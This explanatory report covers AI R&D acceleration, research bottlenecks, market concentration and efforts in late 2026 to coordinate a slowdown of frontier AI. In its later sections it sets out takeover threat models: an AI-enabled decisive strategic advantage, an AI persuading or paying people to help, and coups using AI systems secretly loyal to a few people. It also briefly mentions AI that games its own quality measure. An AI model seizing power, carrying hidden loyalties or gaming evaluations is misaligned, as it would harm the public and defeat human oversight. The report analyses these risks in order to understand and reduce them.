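METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research packs many years of progress at the current rate into months. Cotra writes that if METR's estimated acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Both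 extrapolate from about a year of faster progress, and METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Compounding at the low end would hardly be noticeable for years.

A recent technical change strengthens the case. Early reasoning models stopped making progress on a problem once they had thought about it for as long as they ever had in training. In an essay for Forethought (2026), James Tillman argues that some newer models keep making progress far beyond that point. A company could then use 10²⁴ calculations on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient learning algorithm, without having trained the model on many problems that need as much computation. That is about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Tillman thinks developers began to master this technique only within the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and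 cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress.

### Compute, experiments and work that resists automation

Research includes many different tasks, and the ones AI can't do may hold up the rest. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, made this precise. In Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. For a given budget, Jones's equations imply an upper limit of

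(1 − *γ*)^(−1/*q*).

Here *γ* is the share of tasks that AI does, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strict the bottlenecks are. When *q* is 1, every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. When *q* is lower, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another.

| Share of tasks AI does | Largest speed-up, strict bottlenecks (*q* = 1) | Largest speed-up, looser bottlenecks (*q* = 0.5) |
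|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

These limits apply even if AI does its share instantly and at no cost. Automating another task can therefore matter more than making AI much better at tasks it already does. Jones also shows that a 1 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of the budget spent on machines. As AI gets better at the same tasks, that share falls and further improvements speed up research less.

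Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck in AI research, because a team needs chips to test its ideas, however quickly it comes up with them. Huxiu adds that a large training run takes months and that companies can't quickly get more chips. But AI might make better use of the chips they have, for example by choosing more informative experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

People who accept that compute is a limit still disagree about how much it matters. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Anthropic thought its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood guessed that five times would be enough, and read a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight. The formula Tadepalli used, which raises labour to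 the power of 0.55, gives 3.5. If Anthropic is right, a company could automate most of its researchers' work and gain little speed.

The formula and Jones's model also give different results for very large improvements. In the formula, a hundred times as much research labour makes progress about 13 times as fast even with no extra compute, and more labour always helps. In Jones's model, which has strict bottlenecks, progress stops speeding up once the automated tasks take almost no time. It is hard to tell from past data which is more realistic, because no developer has ever had a hundred times as much labour for the same number of chips.

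Judging results may be another bottleneck. An AI can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but it can't so easily tell whether a new research direction is promising. Huxiu warns that if a company lets AI grade its own work by a crude measure of quality, the system may learn to score well without improving. People can judge the work instead, but the company then has to wait for them. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

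An expert workshop in July 2025 heard two views of the use of AI in research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see it as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's findings make the second view harder to defend in Anthropic's case. They show that the company had not clearly reached a bottleneck by October 2026, when people were still doing much of the most important work, but they don't rule out bottlenecks.

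### One developer or the whole field

Every developer with a good model has a feedback loop, so even a strong loop is not enough to put one company far ahead. For one company to accelerate alone, its best model must be much more useful for research than anything its rivals can use. Withholding the model helps, because once the company sells it, rivals can get the same help from it, as Alibaba reportedly did from Claude. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models help outsiders more than OpenAI's internal models help OpenAI, and that many people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models.

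The head start must also last long enough for the company to use it. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and works twice as fast as its rivals in that time, it gains a lead equal to three months of progress at the old pace. If rivals then get the same model, or build one as good, the company needs another exclusive model to extend its lead. A company that releases its models promptly, or waits before using them for research, gives up some of this advantage.

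A company's compute determines how much it can do with its head start. Epoch AI points out that a company with more chips can run more copies of the best AI on its own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A follower with fewer chips could buy access to the same model but couldn't run as many copies or experiments. Tillman's argument supports the same conclusion, because a model that keeps improving as it uses more compute is most valuable to whoever has the most compute to spare.

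The company's discoveries must also stay inside it. Automation could help, since a discovery that only a few employees understand is less likely to leave with someone who changes jobs. But AI could also help a follower reconstruct a method from a paper, a product or a rumour, and so absorb discoveries faster. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

If AI speeds up research for rivals as well as the leader, they can stay the same number of months behind, but that delay matters more. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. When software efficiency doubles every eight months, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency doubled every month, the leader's software would be eight times as efficient.

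## What this means for the concentration of capability

A developer whose software is eight times as efficient as its rivals' can build better models, but it does not automatically get more customers, revenue or influence over governments. A few organisations may hold most of one of these while many share the others, so the number that "have" advanced AI depends on what is counted.

| What may be concentrated | Who holds it in December 2026 | Rough number |
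|---|---|---|
| Ability to train the most capable released models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 3 companies |
| Ability to train a large general model | Those three, Meta, xAI, Amazon and the main Chinese developers | About 12 companies |
| Use of unreleased frontier models | The leading developers' staff and chosen partners | A few companies and their partners |
| Use of a strong model without its owner's permission | Anyone with enough servers to run open weights | No fixed limit |
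| Access to a strong model through a service | Customers and users of free versions | A billion people or more |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 5 companies with 71% |

The power an organisation gains by using AI is harder to measure, because it depends on who else has the same capability and what other resources the organisation has. A government with a hacking tool that nobody else has gains power over others, whereas ten thousand hospitals using the same model gain no power over each other. Money, factories or an army can make the same model much more useful.

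### Measuring concentration in the market

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

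Measured concentration depends on which firms count as independent. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 at 39 per cent, Microsoft's at 30 and Google DeepMind's at 7. These three alone contribute 2,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and if the two companies count as one supplier, the figure rises to 4,810.

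You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August 2026. That was about ten times that of China's six leading AI firms. The table below splits the revenue evenly between OpenAI and Anthropic because this gives the lowest index. The last two rows add a guess of $50 billion for everyone else, since companies such as Google earn much of their AI revenue inside larger businesses.

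| Other AI revenue | Share of OpenAI and of Anthropic | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% each | 4,150 | 2.4 |
| $50 billion, all Google's | 32% each | 2,930 | 3.4 |
| $50 billion, divided among 50 small firms | 32% each | 2,040 | 4.9 |

The market is highly concentrated in all three cases. The concentration index also depends on how the market is defined. For compute, it is about 2,200 among the five US developers that use the most, but those five contribute only about 320 points if the market includes all the AI compute in the world.

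### Four ways capability could end up

Who can train frontier models depends mainly on how large individual advances are, whether knowledge of them spreads, and how evenly computing power is distributed among developers.

| Advances | Knowledge | Who has frontier capability if compute is equal | If compute is very unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Spreads | Many developers, all close together | The richest few, with the rest some months behind |
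| Small | Stays secret | Established developers, whose secrets roughly cancel out; newcomers start far behind | Those that can run the most experiments, which slowly pull away |
| Large | Spreads | Everyone, in sudden jumps | Only those with enough compute to get the idea's full benefit |
| Large | Stays secret | The discoverer, until a rival finds the same idea | A rich discoverer, possibly far ahead; a poor one may have to sell |

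Developers of open models are now closest to the case where advances are small and knowledge is shared. They use one another's methods, but most have much less compute than the leaders. The three leading US companies keep more of their recent methods secret but still stay within weeks or months of one another, as we would expect if each had many small secrets. Reasoning models show that even a large secret may last only months.

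A small developer with a good idea may be unable to exploit it alone. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of new models was a major reason for these deals, which moved talent to richer companies without a formal takeover.

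### Concentration without sudden jumps

Gradual progress gives followers time to react, but it doesn't ensure they can afford to. American retailing became concentrated over decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) report in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and was sharing live sales data with suppliers by 1991. Many such improvements and takeovers of smaller chains changed the industry without a sudden leap.

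AI could become concentrated in a similar way if development costs grow faster than the market. Suppose customers pay AI companies $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support five developers. If development costs triple every year while the $100 billion only doubles, the market can support three developers after one year, two after two years and one after three.

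Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew about threefold a year. They argue that this rising cost increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They were unsure whether costs or revenue would grow faster. So far in 2026, revenue has grown faster for the leaders, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rising 3.5-fold in about eight months. This leaves room for more than one leader, but it doesn't help a developer whose revenue grows slowly.

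### Why the market might tip, and why it might not

A market tips when one firm's lead brings it the customers, data or money to extend that lead. Many online platforms competed for years at heavy losses before one or a few survivors earned large profits. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same conditions in AI. A model costs a great deal to train but little to run for one more customer, and the same model can edit a letter, plan a holiday or check a program. Users tend to stay with the service they know. A developer with better internal models can also use them to build the next ones faster, so its lead can grow, as in the two-developer model.

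Other features of the market make tipping less likely. People join a social network because their friends use it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of their quality. If the value of extra data falls quickly enough as a firm collects more, user data can even help a firm that is behind catch up.

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In direct comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 per cent of the time. When products are this similar, a firm can win many customers by charging slightly less, so prices had fallen close to the cost of running the models.

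Such low prices may not last, because a firm that only covers its running costs can't pay for the next model. A price war is therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive. The change in leaders is better evidence. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the 2023 spending figures and is now among the leaders, so OpenAI's early advantage did not stop a smaller rival from becoming a leader.

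Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which an AI developer joins with its suppliers or with firms that sell products based on its models. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models and puts them into its office software. An integrated firm could deny chips or data to rivals, or favour its own products. Exclusive contracts can have similar effects. In October 2024 OpenAI required new investors not to fund its competitors. It had also given a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

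Integration can also benefit customers, because a combined firm adds one profit margin to the price where two separate firms would each add their own. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider remedies that would leave firms intact, such as requiring developers to serve similar customers on equal terms, as electricity companies must. *How Lumpy AI Services?* likewise lists the lack of such rules in new network industries as one thing that favours large firms. Korinek and Vipra also suggest slowing a leader's research feedback loop by making developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, though they add that safety might limit how far this should go.

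### Whether AI centralises decisions

AI may also concentrate power among the firms that use it, even if many developers sell it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass most of it on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this by turning more local knowledge into data and letting a head office process more of it.

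They model a business with a head office and *N* local managers, such as a chain of cafés. The head office can coordinate at most *K* cafés. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, while α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could obtain without the head office. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

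Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can coordinate five of them, λ must exceed about 2.5. If AI lets it coordinate all ten, λ must exceed only about 1.24. A chain in which coordination makes effort 1.5 times as valuable would meet the condition only in the second case. The condition is stricter than necessary, so central ownership may also be better in some cases that fail it.

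Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, worked somewhat like this in the 1980s. A program at headquarters gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig found that American industries have generally become more concentrated since the late 1990s, and other studies link this to heavy use of information technology. Those studies cover much weaker systems than the model does, and they don't prove that the technology caused the concentration.

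Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge is hard to put into data, AI may handle rare cases badly, and a distant controller may react too slowly. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. AI could also give local managers knowledge that only the head office used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation. But a chain can rent its AI from any of several developers, so giant firms that use AI could coexist with strong competition among AI companies.

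Large firms can use their money to lobby governments, and those whose AI summarises the news can influence what voters learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political effect will depend more on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account than on centralisation.

### When a lead becomes decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a lead that would put its holder beyond any such control. He called it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. The argument that AI could provide one needs five premises:

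1. One group obtains AI far more capable than anyone else's.
2. The group keeps its lead long enough to use it.
3. It can turn better AI into military, economic or political power.
4. Its rivals can't stop it in time.
5. Its leaders want to take control, and the people and AI systems they depend on go along.

The leading developers are weeks or months apart, so an AI far more capable than any other would probably require much faster progress than today's. Even then, leaks, independent discoveries and imitation could shorten the lead.

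The biggest uncertainty is how quickly an organisation could turn better AI into power. Hacking needs little besides computers, so it could have an immediate effect. Weapons and factories take longer, because somebody has to obtain materials, build machines and test them. Those who think a short lead could be decisive reply that a sufficiently capable AI could invent faster ways to manufacture things and persuade or pay people to help. If gaining power still took years, a lead of a few months would not be decisive.

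Rivals could also act before the process was complete. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it didn't try. Several countries now have nuclear weapons, and a government that feared permanent defeat could threaten to use them or sabotage the leader's data centres. A superior AI might find a way to disable those weapons, or the leader might hide its progress until it was too late for rivals to respond. Even so, the leader could not safely test its plan against a nuclear power, and it could be destroyed if it made one mistake.

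A private company would also have to deal with its own government, which has police and soldiers and can cut off the company's electricity. World domination is therefore a more plausible danger from a powerful state, or from a company working with one, than from a company alone.

Taking over a single country would require a smaller lead. In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, who could refuse, but that AI systems could replace those helpers. They warned that leaders could staff the army or government with AI loyal to them personally, or that someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems other people trust. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

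Such a coup would be hard to carry out while people still do most military and government work. Officials, judges or employees might also notice the preparations. Governments can reduce the danger by testing AI for hidden loyalties and making sure several institutions have access to the strongest systems. These safeguards would be much weaker if the plotters controlled the tests. Exclusive access is the most immediate concern of the three because companies already have models that nobody else can use, though there is no evidence that those models could replace an army.

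### The dangers of many holders

If many independent groups have equally good AI, each can resist another's attempt to take control. But dangerous people also have more ways to get help. When a few companies control the best models, a criminal must get past their safeguards or steal a model. If many developers offer models of similar strength, the criminal can choose the least careful developer, and the careful ones can do little to stop this.

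How much harm the spread of AI capability causes depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. AI that finds a flaw in a program can also help repair it, and a hospital can install the repair within a day. Wide access to such AI therefore helps defenders as well as attackers. Nobody can protect a whole population from a new biological virus that quickly, so the spread of AI that could help someone design one is more dangerous.

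Competition can also make developers less careful. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. As Bostrom warned, a leader has less time for safety work when rivals are close behind.

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can sometimes encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company, and the method probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. He also accepts that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by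 being ahead.

An agreement to slow down is harder to maintain with more developers, because it is more likely that at least one will break it. Each developer would also want to check on the others, which would take 132 sets of inspections if there were twelve developers, or 12 if they shared an inspector. But American and Chinese developers would both have to trust that inspector. A small group can agree more easily, although its members might also agree to raise prices or keep out newcomers.

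One compromise is to let many people use strong AI while only a few companies can train or copy it. This makes misuse easier to stop, but users still depend on those companies. The best arrangement may differ between capabilities, because leaving a capability with a single holder is most dangerous when it could put that group far ahead, and sharing it widely is most dangerous when a single user could do enormous harm with it.

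### A test of coordination in late 2026

With only three leading companies, coordination should be relatively easy. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

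Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time in this race. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months.

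OpenAI proposed shared limits on the day of Amodei's announcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises commercial competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Developers would thus keep competing but agree on when to move to a more capable level.

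Such an agreement needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would stop developers from going below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

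Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considered the measure very useful for research but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. As he notes, perplexity does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so a company could obey the limit and use such training to make its model more capable. The exchange is a good sign for coordination, since companies rarely share such data, but those involved had not announced a common limit by 5 December.

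Forecasters expect the steps Anthropic has taken alone to delay AI progress only slightly. Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effects of the training delay and of a proposed waiting period, during which a company could not use a new frontier model for AI research. Amodei has proposed a period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) made separate calculations for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

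| Action | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

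The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. During a waiting period, researchers can likewise keep using the previous AI model, which is only a little weaker. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods assume these periods remain in force throughout the acceleration. Both sets of forecasts come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

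A six-week delay can still matter a great deal to Anthropic, because a rival that is three weeks behind and doesn't wait could take the lead. A delay by one company can therefore change who is ahead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic acknowledged in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could prove that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic really wanted to slow down. The training delay is weak evidence against his view, because its expected effect is small.

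Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are at most about a year behind, American companies would lose their lead within about a year if only they obeyed a limit. More developers would then have frontier capability, and any later agreement would have to include them.
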